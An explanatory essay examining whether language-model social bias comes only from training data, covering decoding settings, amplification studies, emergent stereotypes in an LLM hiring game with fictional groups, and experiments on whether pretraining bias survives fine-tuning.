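There is a good case that a model only reproduces the bias in its data. Pretraining penalizes a model for exaggerating patterns in its data as well as for understating them. Before training, a transformer has no information about women, nurses or Italians, so whatever it later associates with them must come from text. When Nadkarni and colleagues changed the pronouns near certain professions, the model's bias about those professions changed too. Real models fit their data imperfectly, but a defender of the argument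 can reply that the misfit should shrink with more text and more parameters.

The best-known public statement of the view came in June 2020, after a Duke University program for sharpening blurred photographs turned a pixelated picture of Barack Obama into a white man. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote on Twitter that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". He explained that the program made everyone look white because its training pictures mostly showed white people, and that if trained on pictures from Senegal, it would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, who then co-led Google's team on AI ethics, objected that biased datasets do not account for all the harms of machine learning. LeCun answered that he had meant only this program and had not claimed that biased data were the only cause.

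LeCun's explanation is incomplete even for this program. By his account, the training pictures showed *mostly* white people, but the program made *everyone* look white. The imbalance in the data can explain why the program's output skewed white, but not why it skewed more than the data did.

In her 2021 article *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"*, Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argued that developers' choices about the model, such as how long to train it or how far to compress it, affect which groups it works badly for, as well as the training data. Compression removes some of a model's parameters, or stores them less precisely, so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. In experiments with image classifiers, Hooker and her colleagues found that compression barely changed overall accuracy but disproportionately reduced accuracy on kinds of picture that were rare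 in the training data.

Compression can make a model much less accurate for a small group while barely changing its overall error rate. If a group makes up 5% of the data and the model's error rate for that group doubles from 10% to 20%, this adds only half a percentage point to the overall error rate. The training data are the same before and after compression, so they cannot explain the increase on their own. The error rate rises because the compressed model fits the rarer parts of its data less well.

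### Choosing the likelier word

Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next word, breaks the third premise even if a model has learned its data perfectly. Suppose that, after "The engineer said that", the model gives "he" a probability of 70% and "she" 30%, exactly as in its corpus. Sampling from these probabilities would make about 70 of every 100 engineers men, but greedy decoding would make all of them men.

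Always choosing the more likely word gives the most correct answers. If the corpus has "he" in 70% of cases, writing "he" every time agrees with it 70% of the time, while drawing words at random in the corpus's proportions agrees with it only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). But always choosing the more likely word also distorts the proportions, because "he" then appears in 100% of answers instead of 70%.

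Common settings fall between these extremes. *Temperature* raises each probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature and rescales the results to add up to 1, so a temperature below 1 shifts probability towards the likelier words. *Top-p sampling* keeps only the smallest set of words whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. The table shows how often "she" would appear if "he" were the only alternative.

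| Setting | Model has learned 30% "she" | Model has learned 8% "she" |
|---|---|---|
| Plain random draw | 30% | 8% |
| Temperature 0.7 | 23% | 3% |
| Top-p of 0.9 | 30% | 0% |
| Greedy decoding | 0% | 0% |

Top-p sampling leaves a large minority alone but eliminates a small one, because "he" at 92% already exceeds the threshold.

The bias these settings add reaches users through the outputs they read, and the remedy is to change a setting instead of the corpus. A defender of the data-only argument might fairly reply that the settings are not part of the model, so the bias they add is not in the model either.

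### What the learning method adds

The best-known early measurements of amplification come from image classifiers. In *Men Also Like Shopping* (2017), Jieyu Zhao and colleagues trained a model to label what was happening in a picture and who was doing it. Women were the cooks in 67% of the training pictures of cooking, but the model labeled the cook as a woman in 84% of new ones. A classifier gives only its best guess, so part of the explanation is probably the same as for greedy decoding. For example, if the cook's gender were clear in half the pictures and the model guessed "woman" for all the rest, the share of women would rise from 67% to about 84%.

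In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022), Melissa Hall and colleagues studied the causes of amplification using simple image-classification tasks with built-in biases of known size. Amplification varied with the model's capacity, accuracy, overconfidence and amount of training data, and changed a good deal during training. It occurred mainly when the group was easier to recognise than what the model was supposed to classify. For example, a model that recognises women more easily than saucepans may treat a woman's presence in an image as evidence of cooking.

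These results concern pictures and older models. They show that amplification can happen within one training run, but they don't measure how much a current language model amplifies bias.

Text also leaves gaps that a model has to fill. A corpus might mention many male lorry drivers and many female nurses but never use a pronoun for an ambulance driver. One model might assume the ambulance driver is a man, like the other drivers, and another might assume a woman, like the other hospital staff. Both would fit the corpus equally well, so which one training produces depends on something else, such as the design of the network or the random seed. Changing the seed alone can move a model's bias scores by several points.

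Kabir and colleagues tested the effect of model design by training different kinds of model on the same Wikipedia text, about 1.5 million sentences from each of three years. An *n-gram* model, the older kind, counts how often each word follows the *n* − 1 words before it, and needs a "smoothing" rule to give some probability to sequences absent from its training text. The other models were small transformers with two to six layers and either standard attention or a "sparse" version that uses fewer of the preceding words. The table shows how often some of the models preferred the stereotyped sentence on CrowS-Pairs, before and after the researchers added 1,000 stereotyped sentences written by GPT-4o. The figures for transformers are averages over nine designs.

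| Model | Wikipedia only | With stereotyped sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 2-gram, add-one smoothing | 50.6% | 50.9% |
| 6-gram, add-one smoothing | 25.7% | 25.7% |
| 6-gram, Kneser-Ney smoothing | 48.8% | 48.5% |
| Transformers, standard attention | 42% | 48% |
| Transformers, sparse attention | 47% | 51% |

The 25.7% probably comes from how the scoring treats ties rather than from a strong preference for anti-stereotypes. With add-one smoothing, a 6-gram model that has never seen the previous five words gives every possible next word the same probability, so two sentences of equal length will often tie. The scoring rule counts a tie as a choice against the stereotype. Kneser-Ney smoothing falls back on shorter sequences, which breaks most ties, and the score returns to almost 50%.

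The effect of the added sentences is more informative. They made up less than 0.1% of the text, yet they raised the transformers' average scores by about five points. None of the n-gram models' scores changed by as much as half a point. This difference is evidence against the idea that only the data matter, because both kinds of model had the same change made to their data. The five-point figure is rough because scores also varied by several points between the three years of Wikipedia. The numbers of layers and attention heads made no significant difference among the transformers, so the result is evidence about broad kinds of model more than about the details of their design.

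### From the corpus to the finished chatbot

Thaler and colleagues followed one bias through every stage of a full-sized language model's training. They took up to 100,000 documents from the Dolma corpus for each of 220 occupations and counted how often words such as "she" and "his" appeared in the same sentence as the occupation. Only 28 of the 220 occupations appeared more often with words for women than with words for men. "Homemaker" had the highest share of words for women, at 85%.

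The researchers then tested the base OLMo 7B model, a version with instruction tuning, and a version that also had preference training. For each occupation, they used 23 prompts with four decoding settings and collected 50 responses per combination, for a total of over three million outputs. They kept the outputs that contained words for only one gender and calculated the share that referred to women.

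Their stereotype score measures how far an occupation is from an equal split, averaged over all occupations:

score = mean of |women's share − 0.5|

A score of 0 means that every occupation is evenly split, and 0.5 means that every occupation belongs entirely to one gender.

| | Stereotype score | Average change in women's share, compared with the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma corpus | 0.25 | |
| Base model | 0.35 | −8.5 points |
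| After instruction tuning | 0.21 | +10.5 points |
| After preference training | 0.25 | +27.1 points |

In the last column, the paper calls a positive number "amplification" and a negative one "de-amplification", but the sign shows only whether women's share rose or fell. Women's share was already below half in most occupations, so the base model's −8.5 means that their under-representation grew. If bias amplification is defined as moving further from equal shares, the base model amplified the bias.

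It did so mainly by lowering women's share in 21 of the paper's 22 occupational sectors. Their share rose only in cleaning. In personal care, which includes hairdressers and nannies, the figures imply that women's share fell from about 58% to 52%, closer to an equal split. If the model had exaggerated each stereotype separately, women's share there should have risen.

Decoding does not explain the change, because the researchers found amplification under all four settings, including plain random sampling. Their counting method is a more serious concern, because they counted sentences in the corpus but whole single-gender texts in the outputs. Discarding texts that mention both genders can enlarge a majority by itself. For example, if every text mentioned two people, each with a 30% chance of being a woman, 9% of texts would mention only women and 49% only men, so women's share of the texts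 kept would be 16%. Most outputs probably focus on one person, which would make the distortion smaller, but some of the 8.5 points may come from the counting.

The preference-trained model has the same score as the corpus, 0.25, but often with the opposite slant. In architecture and engineering, the figures imply that women's share was about 19% in the corpus, 12% in the base model's texts and 70% in the preference-trained model's. The tuned models also kept part of the old pattern, since women's share rose much less in manual jobs. In construction, it rose by only 10 points after preference training.

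Men also outnumber women in the fine-tuning data. In the instruction-tuning examples, 61% of the gendered words near occupations referred to men. Men outnumbered women by 12.8% in the answers that raters preferred and by 20.4% in the answers they rejected. Thaler and colleagues suggest that the rejected answers pushed the model away from men. This is plausible because preference training rewards the difference between preferred and rejected answers, so a model can end up mentioning a smaller share of men than either set does. If so, the finished model's slant toward women comes from its data, even though none of the datasets has that slant. Nobody has yet tested this by retraining the model on rebalanced preferences.

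The prompts also changed between stages. The base model could not handle requests, so the researchers gave it fragments to continue, such as "On a typical day, the engineer", but they asked the tuned models to do things such as describe a specific person who is an engineer. Some of the jump in women's share after instruction tuning may therefore be due to the wording. Both tuned models received the same prompts, so the further rise from 10.5 to 27.1 points is better evidence that training had an effect.

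### Stereotypes about invented groups

People stereotyped engineers and cooks before any model did. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (2025), Wu, Liu and colleagues at Princeton and the University of Chicago tested whether a model can form a stereotype that nobody gave it. They used fictional groups and had models play a hiring game that psychologists had designed for people.

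In each round of a 40-round game, a model fills one vacancy, such as doctor or janitor, from four applicants, one each from the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. It then learns whether the hire succeeded. Its goal is to make as many successful hires as possible. Every applicant has a 90% chance of success in every job, but the model does not know this.

The researchers sorted the jobs into four classes by how much competence and warmth people associate with them. Doctors rank high on both and janitors low on both, while lawyers rank high only on competence and childcare aides only on warmth. A "stratification index" then measures how far each group ends up in its own class of job:

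index = 2 − average entropy of a group's jobs over the four classes

Entropy, measured in bits, is 2 when a group's jobs are spread evenly over the four classes and 0 when they are all in one, so the index runs from 0 for an even spread to 2 for complete segregation. If every group had 75% of its jobs in one class, 15% in another and 5% in each of the others, the index would be about 0.85, close to the result for people. With 85% in one class and 15% in another, it would be 1.39, the average for the most advanced models tested.

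| Who did the hiring | Stratification index |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.25 |
| People | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, reasoning step by step | 0.89 |
| Average of the most advanced models | 1.39 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly | 1.79 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

Random choice scores above 0 because each group gets only about ten jobs, and a random draw rarely spreads so few evenly. Yildirim (2026) reports in *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On* that the published study covered 15 models and that o3 stratified the applicants most. The newest models were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, according to Tech Brew's *AI has a big workplace bias problem*.

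The result also appeared outside hiring. When Wu and colleagues had models assign refugees to cities or conscripts to military camps, with no points for success, the index averaged 1.13 for refugees and 1.26 for conscripts.

### How too little exploration creates sampling bias

Anyone who learns from their own choices has to balance repeating what has worked (exploiting) against trying less familiar options to learn about them (exploring). *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result From Locally Adaptive Exploration* (Bai, Fiske and Griffiths, 2022) uses this trade-off to explain why people see differences between groups that do not differ. When an early choice succeeds, people are discouraged from trying alternatives that are just as good.

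A manager in the hiring game might repeat a choice after each success and switch groups after each failure. If this manager happens to hire a Tufa for the first of a game's ten jobs in the doctors' class, all ten will go to Tufas if none of the first nine hires fails. The chance of that is 0.9⁹, or 39%. If the manager instead hired a Weki first, who failed, and hired only Tufas from then on, the record would show a success rate of 0% for Wekis as doctors, based on one hire, and about 90% for Tufas.

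Every entry in this record is accurate, and the applicants were equally able in every round, but the record is misleading because the manager's choices determined whose results it contains. This is sampling bias, like that of a web crawler that keeps returning to the same sites. If the manager overrates a group, hiring more people from it produces results that correct the estimate, but a manager who underrates a group stops hiring from it, so no new result can correct the mistake.

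Ordinary hiring software has the same weakness. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) point out in *Hiring as Exploration* that standard algorithms learn from the records of past applicants and then only exploit what they have learned. They built a résumé screener that also explores, by giving credit to applicants whose quality is uncertain but might be high.

The researchers had made success equally likely for everyone, so the only skewed data in the experiment came from the model's own choices. It is therefore not obvious that any improvement to the training corpus would have prevented the stereotypes, although one could still call the results of each round "data" and say that the model learned from them faithfully.

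### Did the models bring their stereotypes with them?

The names might have carried some association from the training text. "Tufa", for instance, might resemble words that often appear near "doctor". Wu and colleagues checked for this and found that a group's typical jobs changed from one game to the next, about as much as they did with human players. They also offered models single vacancies with no history, 400 times in all, and got an index between 0.03 and 0.23, below the 0.25 for random choice.

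The comparison with 0.25 is too lenient because that figure comes from games with only 40 hires. Over 400 independent choices, chance would produce an index of about 0.02. When Claude Sonnet 4 answered directly, it had the highest index on this check and the most similar assignments from game to game, so its score of 1.79 may partly reflect a preference it had from the start. For most of the other models, an initial preference is a poor explanation of such large effects because their assignments varied between games.

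*Your AI Bosses Are Still Prejudiced* (2025) tested AI agents without using names. When agents were identified only by numbers, other agents began with nearly uniform views about who suited which job, but the paper reports that stereotypes emerged as they worked together. When agents had short personal descriptions, inherited stereotypes appeared at once. For example, an agent described as a 28-year-old man with glasses scored 0.52 for data scientist, though his description mentioned no qualifications.

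### Stronger models and possible remedies

In every family that Wu and colleagues tested, newer and larger models stratified the groups more. Claude Sonnet 4's index was over eight times that of the older Claude 3 Haiku when both answered directly. Models that did better on BBQ, the question-answering test, tended to do worse in the game. Wu and colleagues suggest that stronger models draw more precise inferences from past results. A weak model that ignored the results would hire almost at random and look fair, much as a model that always answers "A" looks unbiased on BBQ.

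Stratifying was not a mistake under the rules of the game. Any way of hiring produces about 36 successes in 40 rounds, so a model told to maximise successes has no reason to spread the jobs across groups. In another version, where the choice did matter, the groups had different success rates, from 75% to 90%, for each class of job. Afterwards, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the best group for a class 26% of the time, when guessing would give 25%, and doubling the number of rounds did not help.

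Wu and colleagues conclude that early feedback had misled the models, but the test was very hard. Even a manager who spread the hires evenly would see only two or three members of each group in each class over 40 rounds, and five over 80. That is too few to reliably tell a success rate of 90% from one of 75%.

Making the models' choices more random by raising the temperature to 1.5 did not significantly reduce stratification in three of the four models tested. This makes sense if the models were nearly certain of their choices, since an option with a 99% probability against a single alternative still has a 96% probability at that temperature. Telling a model more about the applicants helped in the refugee version, provided the information was relevant. Adding age and education lowered the index by 0.70 on average, and adding hair colour and tattoo shape lowered it by 0.42.

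The most effective remedy was to tell the models that diversity was part of their goal. Almost all of them then stratified less than random choice would, though Gemini remained biased. When groups really do suit different jobs, however, this instruction lowers the number of successful hires, and an employer seldom knows in advance whether they do.

A chatbot that answers one isolated question has no past decisions to misread, so these stereotypes are a risk mainly for systems that decide repeatedly and remember the results. If an employer trains its next model on those results, the first model's biased choices become data bias for the second.

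## Whether bias from pretraining survives fine-tuning

Hugging Face describes the open models it distributes on pages called model cards. The cards for *GPT-2* and *BERT base model (uncased)* both give examples of biased output, followed by the sentence "This bias will also affect all fine-tuned versions of this model." The GPT-2 card lists five continuations of "The Black man worked as a", including "man-eating monster" and "slave". The BERT card lists the five jobs the model rates most likely for a man, including carpenter and mechanic, and the five for a woman, including maid and prostitute.

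According to Hugging Face's *Bias and limitations*, fine-tuning a model on your own data "won't make this intrinsic bias disappear". This is a prediction, because all the examples come from two models before fine-tuning. It covers every later version, whatever the task or new data. Hugging Face's staff wrote it, not the developers of the two models, and they repeat the point in a course for programmers.

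Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, named this idea the bias transfer hypothesis. In its strong form, the bias a model acquires in pretraining largely determines its bias after fine-tuning, while in its weak form, pretraining bias only contributes to it. If the strong form is true, removing bias from the base model would remove it from nearly all models fine-tuned from it, and the fine-tuning data would hardly affect their bias.

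Finding the same bias before and after fine-tuning does not establish that it carried over from pretraining. Suppose a base model associates surgeons with men, and still does after being fine-tuned to sort biographies by occupation. The association may have survived from pretraining. But people in the same society wrote both the pretraining text and the biographies, so the model could also have learned it again from the biographies. To distinguish these explanations, researchers have to change either the base model or the fine-tuning data and keep the other fixed.

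### Changing the model before fine-tuning

Steed and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a relative of BERT with 125 million parameters, for two classification tasks. One was to identify a person's occupation from an online biography. The dataset has over 400,000 biographies from Common Crawl, covering 28 occupations, and each refers to its subject as either "he" or "she". The researchers used a version without these pronouns, but other clues to gender remain, such as "mother". If few surgeons' biographies contain such words, a classifier can learn to treat them as evidence against "surgeon". The fine-tuned model was still about 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose original biography used "he" as one whose original biography used "she".

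The other task was to detect toxic comments among just under 130,000 from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The researchers chose 50 terms for groups of people, such as "gay" and "Muslim", and measured how often the classifier flagged harmless comments that contained them.

They also measured bias in the base model. For occupations, they compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" in sentences such as "She applied for the position of surgeon", adjusting for each pronoun's baseline probability. For the group terms, they had the model complete sentences about, for example, a Muslim friend, and used another program to score how negative the 20 most likely words were.

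Before fine-tuning, the researchers altered the base model in several ways. They added uniform or Gaussian (bell-curve) random noise to its word vectors. For the biographies, they also used SentDebias, an algorithm that estimates the direction in which male and female words differ and subtracts it from the vectors. Most drastically, they replaced all the pretrained parameters with random ones, so that the model learned only from the fine-tuning data. The table shows how closely each altered model's biases correlated with those of the ordinary model, across the 28 occupations or the 50 terms.

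| Change to the base model | Biographies, before fine-tuning | Biographies, after | Comments, before fine-tuning | Comments, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SentDebias at 50 times normal strength | 0.87 | 0.96 | – | – |
| Uniform noise | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.29 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| No pretraining | −0.08 | 0.93 | −0.21 | 0.64 |

The best evidence against the strong form of the claim comes from a model trained only on the biographies, with no pretraining. It was less accurate overall than a fully pretrained model (80.4% against 86.3%) but showed almost the same pattern of bias, so pretraining was not necessary for the pattern.

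The evidence from the comments is more mixed. Without pretraining, the correlation was only 0.64 and the typical bias was modestly smaller, though the largest biases, such as the one against "gay", did not shrink. The model without pretraining was also a poor classifier, with an accuracy of 67.4% compared with 94.3%, so some of the difference may come from its general mistakes.

The researchers then used regression to estimate how closely the later bias followed the base model's bias and the bias in the fine-tuning data. For the biographies, they measured data bias as the share of women in each occupation. For the comments, they used the share of a term's mentions that were in toxic comments. In simplified form, the equation is

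later bias = constant + *b*₁ × pretraining bias + *b*₂ × bias in the fine-tuning data

The base model's bias correlated with the later bias in both tasks (0.43 for biographies and 0.59 for comments). But if the strong form were true, *b*₁ should be positive and larger than *b*₂. The table gives the estimates for the ordinary pretrained model.

| Estimate | Biographies | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| *b*₁, leaving out the fine-tuning data | 0.043 | 0.569 |
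| *b*₁, with the fine-tuning data included | −0.068 | 0.568 |
| *b*₂ | 0.485 | 0.657 |

In the biographies, the positive relationship with pretraining bias disappeared, and even reversed slightly, once the regression included the share of women in each occupation. Across all the pretrained versions, an occupation with 10 percentage points more women had a 6.5% higher ratio of women's to men's recognition rates. Reducing the base model's bias by as much as SentDebias did for nurses was associated with a change of only 0.5% in this ratio.

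Steed and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuning data explain most of the link in both tasks, but their estimates for the comments don't support this well. Including the fine-tuning data left *b*₁ almost unchanged, at 0.57. Comparing *b*₁ with *b*₂ is also misleading because they are in different units. A typical difference in pretraining bias between terms (one standard deviation, or 0.1) corresponds to about 5.7% more false alarms, while 10 percentage points more toxic mentions corresponds to about 6.6% more. Pretraining therefore looks like a substantial contributor for this task, as the weak form predicts.

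Reducing bias at an earlier stage can also have a lasting effect. Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned RoBERTa twice. They first trained it on a labelled dataset while reducing the model's bias. They then discarded the final layer, which assigns the labels, and fine-tuned the rest on new data without bias mitigation.

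For hate speech, the first round penalised the model whenever removing a group name such as "Muslim" changed its prediction a lot. The researchers used posts from the social network Gab and from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. Their bias score adds up the gaps between each group name's false alarm rate and the overall rate, so a lower score means less bias.

| Final training data | No first round | First round, no mitigation | First round, with mitigation | Mitigation in the final round |
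|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gab, after other Gab posts | 21.5 | 17.7 | 10.0 | 4.8 |
| Gab, after Stormfront | 20.0 | 14.0 | 12.2 | 4.2 |
| Stormfront, after Gab | 11.5 | 8.3 | 6.9 | 3.8 |

The mitigation clearly lasted when both rounds of training used posts from Gab. When the two rounds used different datasets, most of the improvement came from the extra round of training itself. Mitigation lowered the score by only 1.8 and 1.4 points more, which is within the variation between runs. Mitigation always worked much better when it was applied in the final round.

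In tests for toxic language, mitigating bias during training on one collection of tweets left a small benefit after training on another. The classifier correctly left 81.2% of tweets in African American English unflagged, compared with 79.0% when the first round had no mitigation. In the gender tests, fine-tuning a model on the biographies first made it more biased after it was fine-tuned on a general task of working out who a pronoun refers to. Its gap between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences on WinoBias was 10.5 points, compared with 8.0 for a model that skipped the biographies. Mitigation in the biographies round reduced the gap to 9.3, so some bias from earlier training seems to have lasted through later training.

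These results are compatible with those of Steed and colleagues, because the interventions were very different. SentDebias edits word vectors without reference to any task. In the hate-speech experiments, Jin and colleagues trained the whole model not to rely on group names when judging offensive language, then fine-tuned it on another task of the same kind. Their evidence is about bias and mitigation from an earlier round of fine-tuning, so it supports the hypothesis about pretraining only indirectly.

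### Changing the fine-tuning data

The share of women in an occupation predicts the classifier's bias well, and Steed and colleagues tested whether equalising the shares would remove it. They discarded biographies with the more common pronoun until each occupation had as many women as men, but the biases afterwards correlated at 0.94 with those before. Rebalancing changes the share of surgeons in the data who are women, but not how their biographies describe them. If the women's biographies read more like those of other professions, the classifier can still misclassify them.

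Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, repeated much of this work with BERT and appear to contradict it. They write in their abstract that, after pretraining, "even slight changes to co-occurrence rates" in the fine-tuning data have a significant effect on bias. Their experiments do not support this claim. Equalising the pronouns had no visible effect on the pretrained model, and in their conclusion they call changes to co-occurrence insufficient.

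A much larger change to the biographies did reduce the pretrained model's bias for every occupation. Baksi and colleagues searched BERT's vocabulary for words that were common in the biographies and had vectors closest to those of "he" and "she". They checked by hand that the words related to gender, deleted the top 75 from every biography, and fine-tuned again. Choosing the words by how far each one leaned towards the female end of a gender direction gave very similar results.

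The two studies therefore agree on what they both tested. They differ because deleting 75 kinds of gendered word removes the clues, while rebalancing only changes how many people of each gender supply them. Deleting the words reduced the bias without altering the pretrained model, which is further evidence against the strong form.

Deleting text from the toxic-comments data had a different effect, which is the clearest evidence of transfer in classifiers. Steed and colleagues removed all mentions of the 50 group terms from the fine-tuning data. In a model without pretraining, the resulting pattern of bias had almost no correlation with the original one (0.09), while in the pretrained model the correlation was still 0.93. The pretrained model also classified a text consisting only of the word "gay" as toxic, although the word was no longer in the fine-tuning data. The bias must have depended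 on pretraining, either because the model had learned hostile associations with the word itself or because it had learned that the word resembled others in the toxic comments.

The fine-tuning data alone could also produce this bias. When the data contained the terms, a few mentions were enough to give a model without pretraining the same biases as the pretrained one. Either source was therefore enough to cause bias in this task, even with the other removed. This also explains why pretraining can look irrelevant in experiments that change only the base model.

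### Models that write text

A model that writes text can add a stereotype nobody asked about, unlike a classifier, which can only choose among the labels it is given. Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?*, studied this in models that summarise articles. They collected the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia biographies and replaced each person's name with one from another country. In one example, they changed the name of the French sprinter Antoine Richard to Naoki Tsukahara, but the rest of the paragraph described an athlete from France. The model's summary gave Tsukahara's birthplace as Tokyo and his parents as a Japanese father and a French mother.

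Each summary is judged against its article, so a summary that gives the nationality suggested by the name instead of the one in the article is wrong. The researchers measured the association in the base model by having it complete the sentence "[Name] is a citizen of" and counting how often it chose the country the name came from. They then fine-tuned a model called BART on news articles with short summaries, training either the whole model, only small added modules called adapters, or only the last layer.

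| | Names from the Americas | Europe | Asia | Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model matches name to country | 14% | 55% | 71% | 35% |
| Wrong nationality, whole model fine-tuned | 2.8% | 13.1% | 27.1% | 3.7% |
| Wrong nationality, adapters only | 2.1% | 8.1% | 12.8% | 1.4% |
| Wrong nationality, last layer only | 0.7% | 3.0% | 11.6% | 1.0% |

Asian names produced by far the most errors in every version. Across individual countries, the strength of the base model's association correlated with the error rate at about 0.8. Fine-tuning BART on two other collections of news summaries greatly reduced the errors, but the correlations remained, at 0.91 and 0.94. Ladhak and colleagues conclude that the choice of data and method changes the number of errors but not which nationalities they affect most.

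Their table also shows why a correlation is incomplete evidence that a bias has survived. Adapters roughly halved the overall error rate, from 12.9% to 6.7%, but the rates for the four regions still correlate at about 0.98 with those of the fully fine-tuned model. The correlation doesn't measure this drop in errors, but users would notice it. Someone with a Vietnamese name benefits from half as many errors, even if people with American names still have far fewer.

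The study did not alter the associations in a base model and then fine-tune it again, so it is weaker causal evidence than an experiment that does. The summarisers could have learned some of the association from the fine-tuning data, because news articles also link names with countries. The similar pattern across three fine-tuning datasets makes pretraining the more likely source, but all three were collections of English news. A second summariser, PEGASUS, made far fewer errors than BART, with an error rate of 4.6% for Asian names. It copied much longer stretches of the original article, so it had fewer opportunities to make up details.

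How much of a pretrained model stays unchanged during fine-tuning is a poor guide to how much of its bias will reach users. BART was less biased when fewer of its parameters were trained. *Bias in Opinion Summarisation from Pre-training to Adaptation* (2024) also found less political bias in summaries of social media posts when fewer parameters were tuned, and found that the variety of topics in the fine-tuning data was critical. When Jin and colleagues kept all the parameters below the final layer fixed in the second round, bias fell in one of their three comparisons and rose in the other two.

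Evidence from prompting looks even stronger than the evidence from summaries, but is less informative about fine-tuning. Mackraz, Sivakumar and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models*, tested four models from the Llama 3, Falcon and Mistral families on WinoBias. They measured bias by comparing how often a model chose each occupation when the sentence had a male pronoun and when it had a female one. They did this first using the probabilities the model gave to two occupations as the next words, then using its answers to multiple-choice questions. The two sets of results correlated at 0.94 or more. The correlations remained at least 0.92 when the prompt told the model to promote equality or to be misogynistic.

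But all four models had already been instruction-tuned, and the researchers took both measurements from the same parameters, without further training. The study therefore shows that a model's occupational stereotypes are similar under two kinds of test, not that they survived fine-tuning. Here too, the size of the bias changed more than its pattern. In the largest Llama model, the average bias was 22% when measured by next-word probabilities and 10% when measured with multiple-choice questions.

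### Exchanging the instruction data

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) provides the most direct comparison of pretraining with fine-tuning data. It examines cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from rational judgement like those psychologists have found in people. In anchoring, for example, a model might recommend a larger budget share if the question first mentions an irrelevant number, such as 74%.

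The researchers used two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and two instruction datasets. Tulu-2 consists of conversations between users and an assistant, while Flan combines more than 1,000 language tasks in a question-and-answer format. Each base model is normally paired with one of these datasets, but the researchers trained each model on both. They repeated each of the four combinations with three random seeds to see how much of the variation was due to chance.

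The researchers scored every model on 32 biases by comparing its answers to neutral questions with its answers to versions designed to provoke the bias. Each score runs from −1 to 1, and a positive score means the model is biased in the same direction as people usually are. The researchers could then use the 32 scores to calculate how far apart any two models were.

If pretraining matters more, models with the same base should be closer together than models with the same instruction data. The researchers measured this with the silhouette score. For each model, let *a* be its average distance to the others in its group and *b* its average distance to those in the other group. Its score is

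silhouette = (*b* − *a*) ÷ the larger of *a* and *b*

The average over all models is close to 1 if the groups are tight and far apart, and close to 0 if they overlap.

| How the models are grouped | Silhouette, one score per bias | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups | Silhouette, scores for separate scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.014 | 1.253 | 1.267 | 0.006 |
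| By instruction data | 0.028 | 1.235 | 1.282 | 0.034 |
| By base model | 0.104 | 1.183 | 1.327 | 0.066 |

Grouping by base model separated the models most clearly on every measure. With one score per bias, grouping by instruction data was not significantly better than chance. A clustering program given no information about the models' training also divided them almost exactly by base model when it used the separate scenarios.

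The separation by base model is still small. The silhouette was 0.104 out of a maximum of 1, and models with different bases were only about 12% further apart than models with the same base. The corresponding difference for instruction data was about 4%. With the more detailed scenario scores, instruction data also had a statistically significant effect, about half as large as the base model's by silhouette. The experiment therefore supports the claim that pretraining matters more than fine-tuning data for these biases, but not the claim that fine-tuning data hardly matter.

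"Survival" is also a slightly misleading word. The researchers picked OLMo and T5 partly because fine-tuning moved some of their biases in opposite directions, including a tendency to judge an argument's validity partly by how believable its conclusion is.

| Belief bias for valid arguments | Base model | After its usual fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 0.04 | −0.32 |
| T5 | −0.03 | 0.50 |

Neither base model showed much of this bias. When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the two models' instruction data, most versions of OLMo still had a negative score and most versions of T5 a positive one. They suggest that pretraining leaves a bias that becomes visible only when instruction tuning changes how the model answers. Alternatively, base models may follow the questions so poorly that they score near zero whatever they have learned, as early checkpoints do on BBQ.

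OLMo and T5 differ in design and size as well as pretraining text, and any of these could affect their biases. The researchers also fine-tuned the models with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters and might therefore preserve more of the base model's biases. To check this, they examined versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fully fine-tuned on Tulu-2 or on a collection of ChatGPT conversations. These also grouped by base model, so the result is probably not peculiar to LoRA. It still doesn't separate the effect of pretraining text from the effects of other differences between base models.

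### What could reconcile the results

The explanation with the best experimental support is that bias from pretraining survives or not depending on the content of the fine-tuning data. Nearly every biography contains information about how men and women in an occupation differ, so the fine-tuning data can produce the bias by themselves. The comments without group terms gave the model nothing new to learn about those groups, so it relied on what it had learned in pretraining. Instruction datasets may resemble the second case for most cognitive biases, because few requests and answers have much to do with biases such as anchoring. Itzhak and colleagues did not test this by adding or removing relevant examples.

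The amount of new data seems less important, at least when counted in examples. Steed and colleagues trained on over 320,000 biographies, 80% of the total, and Itzhak and colleagues used a similar number of examples, cutting Flan to 350,000 to match Tulu-2. Yet pretraining had a much clearer influence in the second study. Its models also had more than 50 times as many parameters as RoBERTa, but none of these experiments varied model size while holding the data and task constant.

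Classifiers and text generators plausibly differ in how much bias they keep from pretraining, but this is untested. Developers who turn a base model into a classifier usually give it a new final layer, which learns its labels only from the new data. A summariser keeps more of the parts that produced words in pretraining, so an old association can appear directly in its output. However, RoBERTa's response to the word "gay" shows that classifiers can carry over bias too. A proper test would train the same base model separately as a classifier and as a generator, using the same text, and compare the results.

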